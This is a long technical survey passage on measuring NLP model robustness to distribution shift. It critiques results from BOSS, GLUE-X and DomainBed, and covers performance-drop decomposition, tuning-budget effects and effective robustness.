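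Comments from Civil Comments count as toxic if their toxicity score is at least 0.5. Tweets from Implicit Hate count as toxic only if they are marked as implicit or explicit hate. A crude insult aimed at one person could be toxic under the first rule and benign under the second. Some of the 23-point drop between these datasets may therefore come from their different definitions of toxicity.

### Scores that suggest a constant answer

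A few of BOSS's results seem to reflect only the balance of labels in the test set. Yuan and colleagues tested T5-3B and T0-3B, a related model trained to follow instructions, on the inference datasets without fine-tuning or worked examples. Both scored exactly 46.29 on ContractNLI. Its test set has 2,091 items (17 statements for each of 123 contracts), so each model got 968 right. Two models whose answers depended on the evidence would be unlikely to get exactly the same number right.

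Most likely, both models gave the same answer nearly every time, and that answer is correct for 968 items. Koreeda and Manning describe the labels in their data as imbalanced, with few contradictions, although Yuan and colleagues saw no serious imbalance in the inference datasets and so did not rebalance them. T5-3B's scores of 35.44 on MNLI and 33.53 on ANLI also fit this explanation, since a constant answer would be right about a third of the time if the three labels were equally common. T0-3B scored 44.50 on MNLI, so it must have varied its answers there.

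The contracts' length may have affected the results. They average about 1,700 words, and the prompt put the contract before the statement and the question. If the software cut off long inputs, the statement and the question may never have reached the models. A count of each model's answers would show whether it always gave the same one.

The results for toxicity detection are stranger still.

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
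|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, no worked examples | 10.60 | 80.92 |
| T5-3B, no worked examples | 21.03 | 75.94 |
| LLaMA-7B, with worked examples | 89.70 | 20.17 |

Taken at face value, T0-3B gains 70 points when someone adds typos and distracting sentences to the comments, while LLaMA-7B loses 70. Opposite class balances could explain both. Let π be the share of toxic texts in a test set, r the share of those that a model catches, and s the share of benign texts that it correctly passes. Then

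accuracy = πr + (1 − π)s

If a fraction π of a test set is toxic, a model that calls everything toxic has an accuracy of π and one that calls everything benign has an accuracy of 1 − π, so the two add up to 100%. T0-3B's and LLaMA-7B's accuracies add up to 100.3% on Civil Comments and 101.1% on AdvCivil. These scores suggest that T0-3B called almost everything toxic and LLaMA-7B almost everything benign, and that about 10% of the Civil Comments test set is toxic, compared with about 80% of AdvCivil. The Civil Comments estimate is consistent with Koh and colleagues' version of the dataset, where toxic comments are also a minority.

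The problem also arises with less extreme models. With those class shares, a model that catches 30% of toxic texts and passes 90% of benign ones in both datasets would score 84% on Civil Comments and 42% on AdvCivil. A model that catches 90% of toxic texts and passes 30% of benign ones would score 36% and 78%. Each model recognizes toxicity equally well in both datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of r and s, would be 60% for both models on both datasets.

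TD would not fix this, because a model trained on data like AdvCivil could score 80% by always answering "toxic". Among the fine-tuned models, those with higher scores on Civil Comments had lower scores on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to spurious correlations, but the imbalance may also have contributed.

### Splitting a drop into input shift and changed labelling

A different approach divides the drop in performance between changes in the inputs and changes in how inputs relate to labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this without training a model on the target, but the method requires enough labelled target data to evaluate one.

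Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when its label follows P, and R_Q(x) the same when its label follows Q. The labelling rules can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

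The increase in loss from P to Q then splits into three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is the loss from a larger share of the difficult inputs that were already in the training data. The second is the loss from labels changing while the inputs stay the same. The third is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

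Suppose a sentiment model meets three kinds of text, with the shares and error rates below.

| Kind of text | Share in P | Share in Q | Share in S | Error under P | Error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear opinions | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Mixed opinions | 25% | 25% | 40% | 24% | 44% |
| Hashtags only | 0% | 50% | 0% | n/a | 50% |

The error rate is 9% on the training distribution and 37% on the target. On the shared distribution, it is 12% with the training data's labelling and 20% with the target's. Of the 28-point increase, therefore, 3 points come from a larger proportion of mixed opinions, 8 from different labelling of those opinions, and 17 from the hashtags.

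With real data, nobody has such a table, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess whether an input came from the training data or the target data. If the two datasets are the same size, they weight each example by the classifier's probability that it came from the other dataset. The weighted averages of the model's losses on the training and target data estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], its average losses on the shared distribution.

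Their main example is a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland, so people who looked identical in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop in accuracy to the change in inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

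The same formula works with other variables in place of the input. If the variable is the label, the middle term measures the change in error rates within each class. For the hypothetical toxicity model that falls from 84% to 42%, that term is zero, so the method would attribute the whole drop to the change in the share of toxic texts. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead divides a drop among several simultaneous shifts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among its contributors.

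None of these terms separates unfamiliar text from text that is hard for everyone. In the hashtag example, the 50% error rate could mean that the model never learned to interpret hashtags, or that nobody could tell what the writers felt. A model trained on target data would help distinguish these cases, so the decomposition complements TD but can't replace it.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated their method on census tables and satellite images. It is harder to apply to text because it needs inputs that could have come from either dataset. If a classifier can separate two datasets as accurately as one separated SST-2 from IMDb, they have no shared distribution on which to compare the labelling. A coarser description of each text, such as its topic or the features that a neural network extracts, would restore some overlap. But two texts can match on those features and still deserve different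 labels, so some of the measured change in labelling could come from differences in meaning that the features left out.

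## Comparing training methods across many tasks

The difference between two training methods' scores on the same shifted test set is easier to interpret than a drop in score from ID to OOD data. If the test set contains ambiguous tweets, for example, both models are tested on them. But the result may hold only for that test set.

Yuan and colleagues tested five robustness methods on BOSS, and their results show that a single dataset can be badly misleading about which method is best. In sentiment analysis, a form of ensembling scored 54.98 on SemEval's tweets, five points above vanilla fine-tuning and higher than any other method. It scored below vanilla fine-tuning on the other eight OOD datasets where they tried it, including by almost 12 points on SST's film reviews. Every method except label smoothing, including vanilla fine-tuning, came first on at least one OOD dataset.

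Datasets for the same task also differ in how well they measure robustness. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared OOD scores in question answering with models' reliance on shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented. Some datasets gave a far better estimate of that reliance than others. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2024) also concludes that some out-of-domain tests give no insight into robustness.

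Testing on many tasks reduces the influence of any one dataset. The comparison is still only fair if the researchers keep several other things the same for every method:

- the ID training data and the OOD test sets
- the pretrained model that training starts from
- the tuning budget, meaning how many settings (such as learning rates) each method gets to try
- the data used to choose the final model from those attempts
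- the way of combining scores into a ranking

### Five methods on BOSS

The methods that Yuan and colleagues compared with vanilla fine-tuning work in quite different ways.

- EDA, short for "easy data augmentation", adds altered copies of the training texts. A program replaces some words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes others at random.
- FreeLB makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word, choosing changes that increase the model's loss, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.
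- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right with confidence.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence. With three labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 93.3% for the right label and 3.3% for each of the others.
- Ensembling, in the version they cite, trains the main model alongside a weaker one that relies on a known shortcut. The weaker model already accounts for the examples that the shortcut gets right, so the main model has less to gain from learning it.

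Focal loss multiplies the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, this reduces an example's loss to 1% of its usual value at p = 0.9 and to 25% at p = 0.5.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, build on adversarial training, which can be written as

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(e + δ), y) ]

where e is the text's word embeddings, y its label, δ the added change, ε the limit on its size, and θ the model's weights. The inner maximum looks for the most harmful small change, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. In their tests, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE from 78.3 to 79.4. That is an ID improvement, so it was an open question whether the method would help on shifted text.

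The table gives each method's average change in OOD score on BOSS relative to vanilla fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues did not apply EDA or ensembling to named entity recognition or question answering, and the averages for those two methods also leave out some scores that look like errors.

| Method | OOD datasets | Better than vanilla | Worse than vanilla | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
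| FreeLB | 15 | 9 | 6 | +0.92 |
| Label smoothing | 15 | 7 | 8 | −0.24 |
| Focal loss | 15 | 8 | 6 | −0.44 |
| EDA | 6 | 2 | 4 | −1.94 |
| Ensembling | 8 | 1 | 7 | −6.16 |

EDA's scores on all four toxicity datasets are omitted because they match vanilla fine-tuning's to two decimal places, even on Civil Comments, which has 97,320 test comments. This suggests a copying mistake. Ensembling's WANLI score is omitted because it is listed as 17.79, the same as its ContractNLI score. WANLI has 5,000 test items, so accuracy on it must be a multiple of 0.02 points, which makes 17.79 impossible.

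EDA's largest gain is also doubtful. It scored 46.25 on ContractNLI, nine points above vanilla fine-tuning. That is 967 correct answers, one fewer than the untrained models got, probably by giving the same answer every time. On MNLI, the ID dataset, EDA scored 65.57, compared with 89.40 for vanilla fine-tuning. Deleting or swapping words at random can easily change whether one sentence follows from another, so EDA may have taught the model wrong labels.

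Whether focal loss looks better than vanilla fine-tuning depends on how the results are summarized. It won on more datasets than it lost on, but its average is lower because its score fell by 8.06 points on CoNLL. Without CoNLL, its average change would be +0.11 points.

### How much FreeLB helped

Yuan and colleagues single out FreeLB as the most effective of the five. Its gains are very uneven.

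| Task | Change on each OOD dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | DynaSent +0.56, SemEval −2.02, SST +1.50 | +0.01 |
| Toxicity detection | AdvCivil +6.08, Implicit Hate −1.55, ToxiGen −0.85 | +1.23 |
| Natural language inference | ANLI −0.06, ContractNLI +3.88, WANLI +0.26 | +1.36 |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL −2.44, E-NER +2.83, WNUT +2.32 | +0.90 |
| Extractive question answering | AdversarialQA −0.12, NewsQA +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 | +1.08 |

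FreeLB's changes across the 15 datasets add up to 13.75 points, and AdvCivil and ContractNLI account for 9.96 of them (72%). The average gain on the other 13 datasets is 0.29 points. Winning on 9 of 15 datasets isn't much evidence that FreeLB helps either. If it made no difference and each result were a coin toss, it would win on at least nine about 30% of the time.

FreeLB's gain of 6.08 points on AdvCivil amounts to 50 more correct answers, since the dataset has only 823 comments. FreeLB also lost 1.52 points on Civil Comments. If about 80% of AdvCivil and about 10% of Civil Comments is toxic, as other models' scores suggested, labeling more comments toxic would produce both changes. For example, both results would fit a model that caught 8.3 percentage points more of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 2.6 points more of the benign ones. That might help a moderator, but changing the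 model's threshold could have much the same effect.

Yuan and colleagues report two AdvCivil scores for the vanilla fine-tuning baseline. It scored 57.47 in one experiment, but when they compare fine-tuned models with large language models, they list its score as 50.67 and attribute that number to the same experiment. They don't explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different run or model size. The 6.8-point gap is larger than FreeLB's largest gain on any dataset.

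The comparison has no reported error bars, so it can't rule out a small benefit from FreeLB, but it gives good reason to doubt that any of these methods improves robustness across all tasks. Whether the models were base or large is uncertain. This matters less here because all the methods supposedly started from the same models, but it leaves unclear what size of model the result applies to.

### GLUE-X: eight tasks and three rankings

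*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mainly compares pretrained models rather than training methods. It keeps the training data of eight GLUE tasks and adds 15 OOD datasets, by its own count. It fine-tunes 19 models, from ALBERT-base with 12 million weights to GPT2-large with 774 million, and also prompts GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The human scores come from annotators who saw instructions and a few ID examples, then labelled 1,000 items from each OOD dataset. Yang and colleagues call the scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP provisional.

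| Task and training data | OOD test data | Humans | ELECTRA-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 92.36 | 94.67 | 93.83 |
| Inference (MNLI) | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 84.13 | 76.94 | 76.36 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | NewsQA, converted to the same format | 81.10 | 80.44 | 81.72 |
| Entailment (RTE) | SciTail, HANS | 86.53 | 78.74 | 81.52 |
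| Paraphrase (MRPC) | QQP, Twitter | 79.31 | 69.96 | 72.66 |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | MRPC, Twitter | 78.46 | 77.24 | 72.26 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | SICK | 80.28 | 81.14 | 77.86 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | Grammar Test | 58.98 | 37.85 | 26.30 |
| Average | | 80.14 | 74.62 | 72.81 |

On average, the fine-tuned models lost 20.05% of their ID score, or about 17 points. ELECTRA-large, the best model on both ID and OOD data, fell from 89.18 to 74.62, a relative loss of 16.33%. Human scores fell less, from 87.10 to 80.14.

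Yuan and colleagues criticize GLUE-X for choosing its datasets by popularity rather than by a systematic procedure. The distribution shifts in GLUE-X do vary a lot in severity, from MNLI's mismatched genres to HANS, so the average performance drop depends heavily on which datasets are included, as it does in BOSS and WILDS.

CoLA has an outsized influence on the average. Yang and colleagues average the datasets within each task and then average the eight tasks, so the Grammar Test has four times the weight of Yelp, which shares its task with three other datasets. CoLA also uses a different scale, the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. If acceptable and unacceptable sentences are equally common and a model gets the same share of each right, then

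Matthews correlation = 100 × (2 × accuracy − 1)

so a gain of 5 points in accuracy raises the CoLA score by 10.

CoLA accounts for 1.44 of the 1.81 points by which ELECTRA-large leads T5-large. Without CoLA, the lead would be 0.42 points, and the gap between ELECTRA-large and humans would shrink from 5.5 points to 3.3.

Yang and colleagues therefore also report the Friedman rank, a model's average position over the n tasks:

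rank_F = (1/n) Σ rankᵢ

ELECTRA-large came 1st on four tasks, 2nd on one, 3rd on two and 5th on one, so its average rank is (4 × 1 + 2 + 2 × 3 + 5) / 8 = 2.13. T5-large is close behind at 2.38. Averaging ranks stops one task with a wide spread of scores from dominating, but a lead of 0.01 points counts the same as a lead of 10. On QNLI, BART-large beat ELECTRA-large by 0.01 points, which moved ELECTRA-large down one place.

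The third ranking uses relative loss, (ID − OOD) / ID, which can favor a model because it does worse on ID data. T5-small fell from 80.35 to 65.43, a loss of 18.57%, while ELECTRA-base fell from 85.92 to 67.78, a loss of 21.11%. T5-small therefore ranks 5th for robustness and ELECTRA-base 15th, even though ELECTRA-base scores higher on both kinds of data and is the better choice for new text.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's type may affect robustness more than its size. The three sizes of T5 support this, with relative losses between 17% and 19%. The ELECTRA models support it less well, since the large version lost 16.33% and the base version 21.11%. A model's type also includes its pretraining. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained differently, and RoBERTa-large lost 18.46% while BERT-large lost 20.97%. Some of the differences that look architectural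 therefore probably come from pretraining.

GLUE-X also includes a small comparison of three methods for training RoBERTa-base on MNLI: standard fine-tuning, linear probing (which changes only the final layer), and linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Linear probing did worse than fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data, and the combination did slightly better than fine-tuning alone. Because the comparison covers only one model and one task, it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank elsewhere.

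### Tuning and the choice of a final model

The most careful comparison of training methods, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), used images. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one domain and is then tested on the one left out. In BOSS, by contrast, the model trains on a single dataset and gets no examples of how domains can vary.

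Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared standard training with eight specialized methods. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method on every test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

Vanilla training beat the best results the researchers could find in the literature on the four datasets for which they list earlier records. On Office-Home, which covers everyday objects in four visual styles, it scored 67.5%, compared with a previous best of 65.5%. The researchers suspect that a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning explain the improvement. They note that the special methods might improve with the same treatment, so this result doesn't show that those methods are useless, only that some earlier gains over vanilla training may have come from comparing against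 a weak version of it.

More direct evidence comes from comparisons that gave every method the same advantages. No special method beat vanilla training's average by more than one point, however the final model was chosen. But that choice had a large effect on some comparisons, including one involving invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. That comparison used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another.

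| Data used to choose the final model | Vanilla, all datasets | Best special method, all datasets | Vanilla, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM leads vanilla training by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST when both methods' settings are chosen using examples from the test domain, but the two are level when the settings are chosen using examples from the training domains. A researcher who chose IRM's settings on test data and vanilla training's settings on training data would report a lead of 18 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and that researchers should clearly mark any results that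 rely on test-domain data.

An unequal tuning budget can create an artificial lead. Suppose a method's OOD scores across settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of 20 attempts is then on average 1.87σ above the mean. If σ is 1 point and the baseline gets only one attempt, the new method will on average seem nearly two points better even if it is no better. This assumes that researchers choose settings by OOD score. If they choose by a validation score whose correlation with the OOD score is r, the expected gain is 1.87rσ. Choosing by ID data therefore produces a smaller artificial lead, but it also finds fewer of the settings that really help on new data.

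FreeLB's average gain of 0.92 points on BOSS is well within the range that such differences can produce.

### What the starting model already knows

DomainBed gave each method the same pretrained network on the realistic datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this network made the test unfair. The network had been trained on labelled photos from ImageNet, and several of the supposedly unseen test domains also consist of photos. A method could therefore do well by preserving what the network had already learned instead of learning to generalize from its training domains.

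One study compared linear probing, which leaves most of the pretrained network intact, with fine-tuning. With sketches as the test domain, which look very different from ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%. On photos from the same dataset as the sketches, linear probing scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%. Linear probing also scored higher on Office-Home, with 67.9% compared with 65.5%.

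Linear probing lost its advantage when the network was pretrained on unlabelled images. With one such network, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on Office-Home and linear probing only 43.4%. RoBERTa is also pretrained on unlabelled data, which may help explain why linear probing did so poorly in GLUE-X. Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that language tasks are more complex and freezing the features hurts performance on them more.

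Yu and colleagues then retested ten methods with unlabelled pretraining. The table shows average accuracy on five datasets, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining | ResNet-50, unlabelled pretraining | Vision transformer, unlabelled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 69.6 (6th) | 65.7 (6th) | 71.8 (5th) |
| SWAD | 72.9 (1st) | 69.0 (1st) | 73.8 (1st) |
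| RSC | 69.0 (7th) | 67.9 (2nd) | 72.0 (2nd) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3rd) | 65.4 (8th) | 71.8 (6th) |
| MMD | 65.8 (10th) | 65.9 (5th) | 67.0 (10th) |

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, beat vanilla training by 2.0 to 3.3 points each time. The original DomainBed study didn't test SWAD, so the claim that nothing beats careful vanilla training is too broad, at least for images. These results don't show whether SWAD would do as well on text.

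The changes in rank look bigger than they are. In the last column, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh, so Fishr's fall to sixth means little. RSC's rise with the unlabelled ResNet-50 is more convincing because RSC went from slightly below vanilla training to 2.2 points above it.

MMD ranks last in the first column because of one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 23.4% with a margin of error of 9.5 points. It averaged 76.4% on the other four datasets, close to vanilla training's 76.8%. Yu and colleagues found that MMD's training loss did not fall with the usual range for one of its settings, so they shifted the range. MMD then matched vanilla training's 39.3% on DomainNet with the unlabelled ResNet-50. A benchmark can therefore put a method at a disadvantage by searching an unsuitable range of settings, even if every method gets the same number of attempts.

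They also recommend testing each trained model on several new domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that suit all of them by chance. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, choosing settings by test score raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each of three test domains could have its own settings, and by 0.72 points when all three had to share them. For another three domains, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. BOSS and GLUE-X already have this safeguard for tasks with more than one OOD dataset, as long as researchers use the same settings for all of a task's datasets.

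### New subjects, same choices

Researchers in newer areas have not settled on common tests either. A 2026 review of probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input, found that no two works used the same combination of OOD datasets and that 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift. A probe that loses 20 points on a new kind of text is not necessarily less robust than one that loses 5 points on a new topic, because its test may have been harder.

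Work in 2026 on detectors of machine-written text used two levels of shift. The mild protocol tested detectors on a topic held out of the training data, and the severe one tested them on texts from another benchmark. Holding out a topic can leave everything else unchanged, including which models wrote the texts and how researchers collected them, while switching to another benchmark is likely to change several of these at once. A training method that helps with a new topic might therefore not help on another benchmark if the detector has learned patterns specific to particular text generators. Averaging the results of both protocols would hide this difference.

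## Correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores

A training method can raise a model's OOD score just by making the model better at the task. For example, FreeLB gained an average of 1.08 points on BOSS's three OOD question-answering datasets, but it also gained 0.37 points on SQuAD, the ID dataset. To judge whether the OOD gain is larger than expected from the ID gain, researchers need to know how the two scores usually change together, which they can learn by testing many models.

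Researchers train models on the same in-distribution (ID) data but vary the architecture, size, training time and other settings. They then score each model on an ID test set and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, and plot it as a point with the ID score on the horizontal axis and the OOD score on the vertical axis. A model that scores the same on both tests lies on the diagonal. When the points fall close to a straight line, researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line".

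A straight line often fits raw percentages badly, because accuracy can't go above 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only 2% of them. Researchers therefore usually stretch both axes with the logit function:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the accuracy and a / (1 − a) is the odds of a correct answer. Some use the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which has much the same effect.

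### Effective robustness

A model's distance above the line is its effective robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

ρ(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f))

where OOD(f) and ID(f) are the scores of model f, and β(x) is the height of the line at an ID score of x. They fit the line only to models without any robustness method, so an ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero.

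Suppose that, on the line, the odds of a correct answer on OOD data are a third of the odds on ID data. A model with 90% ID accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so its expected OOD odds are 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. The scores of models A and B below are from an example by Taori and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| Model | ID | OOD | Drop | Expected OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
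| A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 57.1 | +17.9 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 14 | 75.0 | +1.0 |
| B with a robustness method | 80 | 70 | 10 | 57.1 | +12.9 |

Model B has the higher OOD score, but its ID score predicts almost all of it. The third row shows that effective robustness can rise even when a model gets worse. The method raises B's effective robustness by 12 points but lowers its scores on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD score that a method causes, which is −6 points here. They found a similar pattern in real models. On a test of small changes between video frames, image classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious alterations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for one standard network, the average relative robustness of such training was −8.5 points.

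For image models, OOD accuracy can follow ID accuracy closely along a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*. For 1,060 classifiers of small photos, a straight line on probit axes explained 99.7% of the variation in scores on a newly collected test set. Longer training, more examples from the same source and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. The fit was not this close for every shift. On slides of tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

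### Question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of this kind on language, covering over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It uses SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 others as OOD datasets. Four of the 15 come from a team that repeated SQuAD's data collection, and the rest range from medical articles to English exams in China. The paper plots F1 on SQuAD against average F1 on the OOD datasets and describes the relationship as approximately linear on logit axes, but doesn't give an R².

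Models fine-tuned in the usual way, by adding a component that picks out the answer in the passage, followed the same trend regardless of architecture. Size made little difference to the effective robustness of BERT and GPT-2. Methods that train only a small share of the weights didn't help either, and neither did FreeLB and RXF, two related methods meant to improve robustness.

FreeLB's results on BOSS fit this finding. FreeLB raised F1 on SQuAD, the ID dataset, from 93.14 to 93.51, which increases the odds by 6.1%. If the OOD odds rose by the same proportion, as they would along a line with a slope of 1 on logit axes, the three OOD scores would rise by an average of 1.4 points. The actual average gain was 1.1 points. The slope of 1 is an assumption, but when the ID score is near the top of the scale, a small ID gain can account for an OOD gain of this size.

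Models that Awadalla and colleagues prompted, with or without worked examples, lay well above the line. The best model using in-context learning did about as well on the OOD datasets as the best fine-tuned model, but scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model things that help only on SQuAD, raising its SQuAD score but not its OOD scores. Results from GPT models fine-tuned on small samples support this, since their SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

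The average over 15 datasets hides some quite different trends:

- On the new Wikipedia questions, all models lay close to the diagonal.
- On DROP, whose questions require reasoning steps such as arithmetic, progress sped up once models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD.
- On SearchQA, better SQuAD scores brought smaller gains than elsewhere, and most prompted models lost their advantage.

The SearchQA result may be partly due to the test set-up. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). SearchQA's passages average over 600 words, so the cut must often have removed the answer. However, zero-shot models also had no advantage on SearchQA, and Awadalla and colleagues do not mention cutting passages for them.

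### Four patterns in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues studied how OOD scores change as a model learns. They varied the ID score by using small, base and large models, stopping training at different points, limiting the number of training examples, and limiting how many weights training could change. The results fell into three patterns, with one exception.

| Pattern | Datasets | As the ID score rises |
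|---|---|---|
| Linear | All in sentiment analysis and named entity recognition; Implicit Hate and ToxiGen in toxicity detection | The OOD score rises steadily |
| Piecewise linear | All in question answering | The OOD score rises slowly, then quickly |
| V-shaped | All in natural language inference | The OOD score falls, then rises |
| Negative | AdvCivil in toxicity detection | The OOD score falls |

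These categories are rough. Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the fits clearer. Each of their sentiment plots contains two lines, a shallow one mostly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger models. They still counted this pattern as linear because both lines slope upwards.

They also used plain percentage axes, on which a straight logit line looks bent. Take a line with a slope of 1 on logit axes that passes through the fine-tuned T5's scores of 93.14 on SQuAD and 51.19 on AdversarialQA:

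| SQuAD score | AdversarialQA score on the line |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 10.4 |
| 80 | 23.6 |
| 93.14 | 51.2 |

The first 60 points on SQuAD come with a gain of 10 points on AdversarialQA, and the next 33 come with a gain of 41. On linear axes, that would look much like the piecewise pattern. Yuan and colleagues instead suggest that models first learn spurious correlations that work only on the ID data and later learn the task itself. The choice of axes and this order of learning could each explain part of the pattern. But the choice of axes can't explain every bend, because the one Awadalla and colleagues found on DROP appeared on logit axes.

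Label balance may explain the negative trend on AdvCivil, and it could also produce a positive one. T0-3B, which seems to label nearly everything toxic, scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 38.48 on Implicit Hate. A model that labeled everything benign would score about 90 and 62, respectively. Scores in the Implicit Hate plot range from about 40 to 65, so much of the upward trend there may have little to do with recognizing hate.

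### Is the V-shape real?

Yuan and colleagues' main example of a V-shape is the shift from MNLI to ANLI. They propose that models with mid-range in-distribution scores have learned a distracting task, such as spotting word overlap, which the best models learn to ignore. This fits the HANS results, which showed that BERT relied on word overlap.

The V-shaped relationship between MNLI and ANLI accuracy is shallow. As MNLI accuracy rises from about 30% to 90%, ANLI accuracy stays between roughly 28% and 38%, and random guessing would give about 33%. With 3,200 test items, the margin of error for one score is about 1.6 points, so the low point is probably not just noise. A model that scores clearly below chance must be making systematic mistakes.

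The selection of ANLI's items could explain such mistakes, because a BERT or RoBERTa model had misclassified each test item. As T5 learns from MNLI, it probably shares more of those models' errors, which would push its ANLI score below chance even as it gets better at the task. In Nie and colleagues' results, BERT and RoBERTa averaged 19.2 and 31.7 over ANLI's three rounds. T5 scored higher, at 36.19, even though RoBERTa is slightly more accurate on MNLI.

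The image benchmark ImageNet-A consists of photos that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on these photos. Among more accurate models, each extra point on the ordinary ImageNet test set came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. T5-3B made a similar jump on ANLI, scoring 9.78 points higher than the smaller T5 but only 1.24 points higher on MNLI. A line with a slope of 1 on logit axes would predict an ANLI gain of about 3 points.

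Item selection can't explain all three V-shapes, since nobody chose ContractNLI's items to fool a model. Label balance might explain the V-shape on ContractNLI, since a model that stops giving the same answer every time could easily do worse before it does better. WANLI is better evidence for Yuan and colleagues' explanation, because scores on it eventually reach 63%, far above chance, and a language model wrote its examples to contain patterns that are difficult in MNLI. A half-trained model that relies on MNLI's shortcuts should do badly on those examples. The V-shape is therefore plausible for inference in general, but ANLI is a poor dataset for demonstrating it.

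### The same training, repeated 100 times

In most of these plots, each point is a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much that matters by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

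| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Only pairs with subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Only pairs with a passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The last two rows are subsets of the row above them. On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. On pairs that expose the word-overlap shortcut, some runs were nearly always wrong and others were right about half the time. In a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, the 100 runs would form an almost vertical strip, and ID accuracy would barely predict a run's OOD accuracy.

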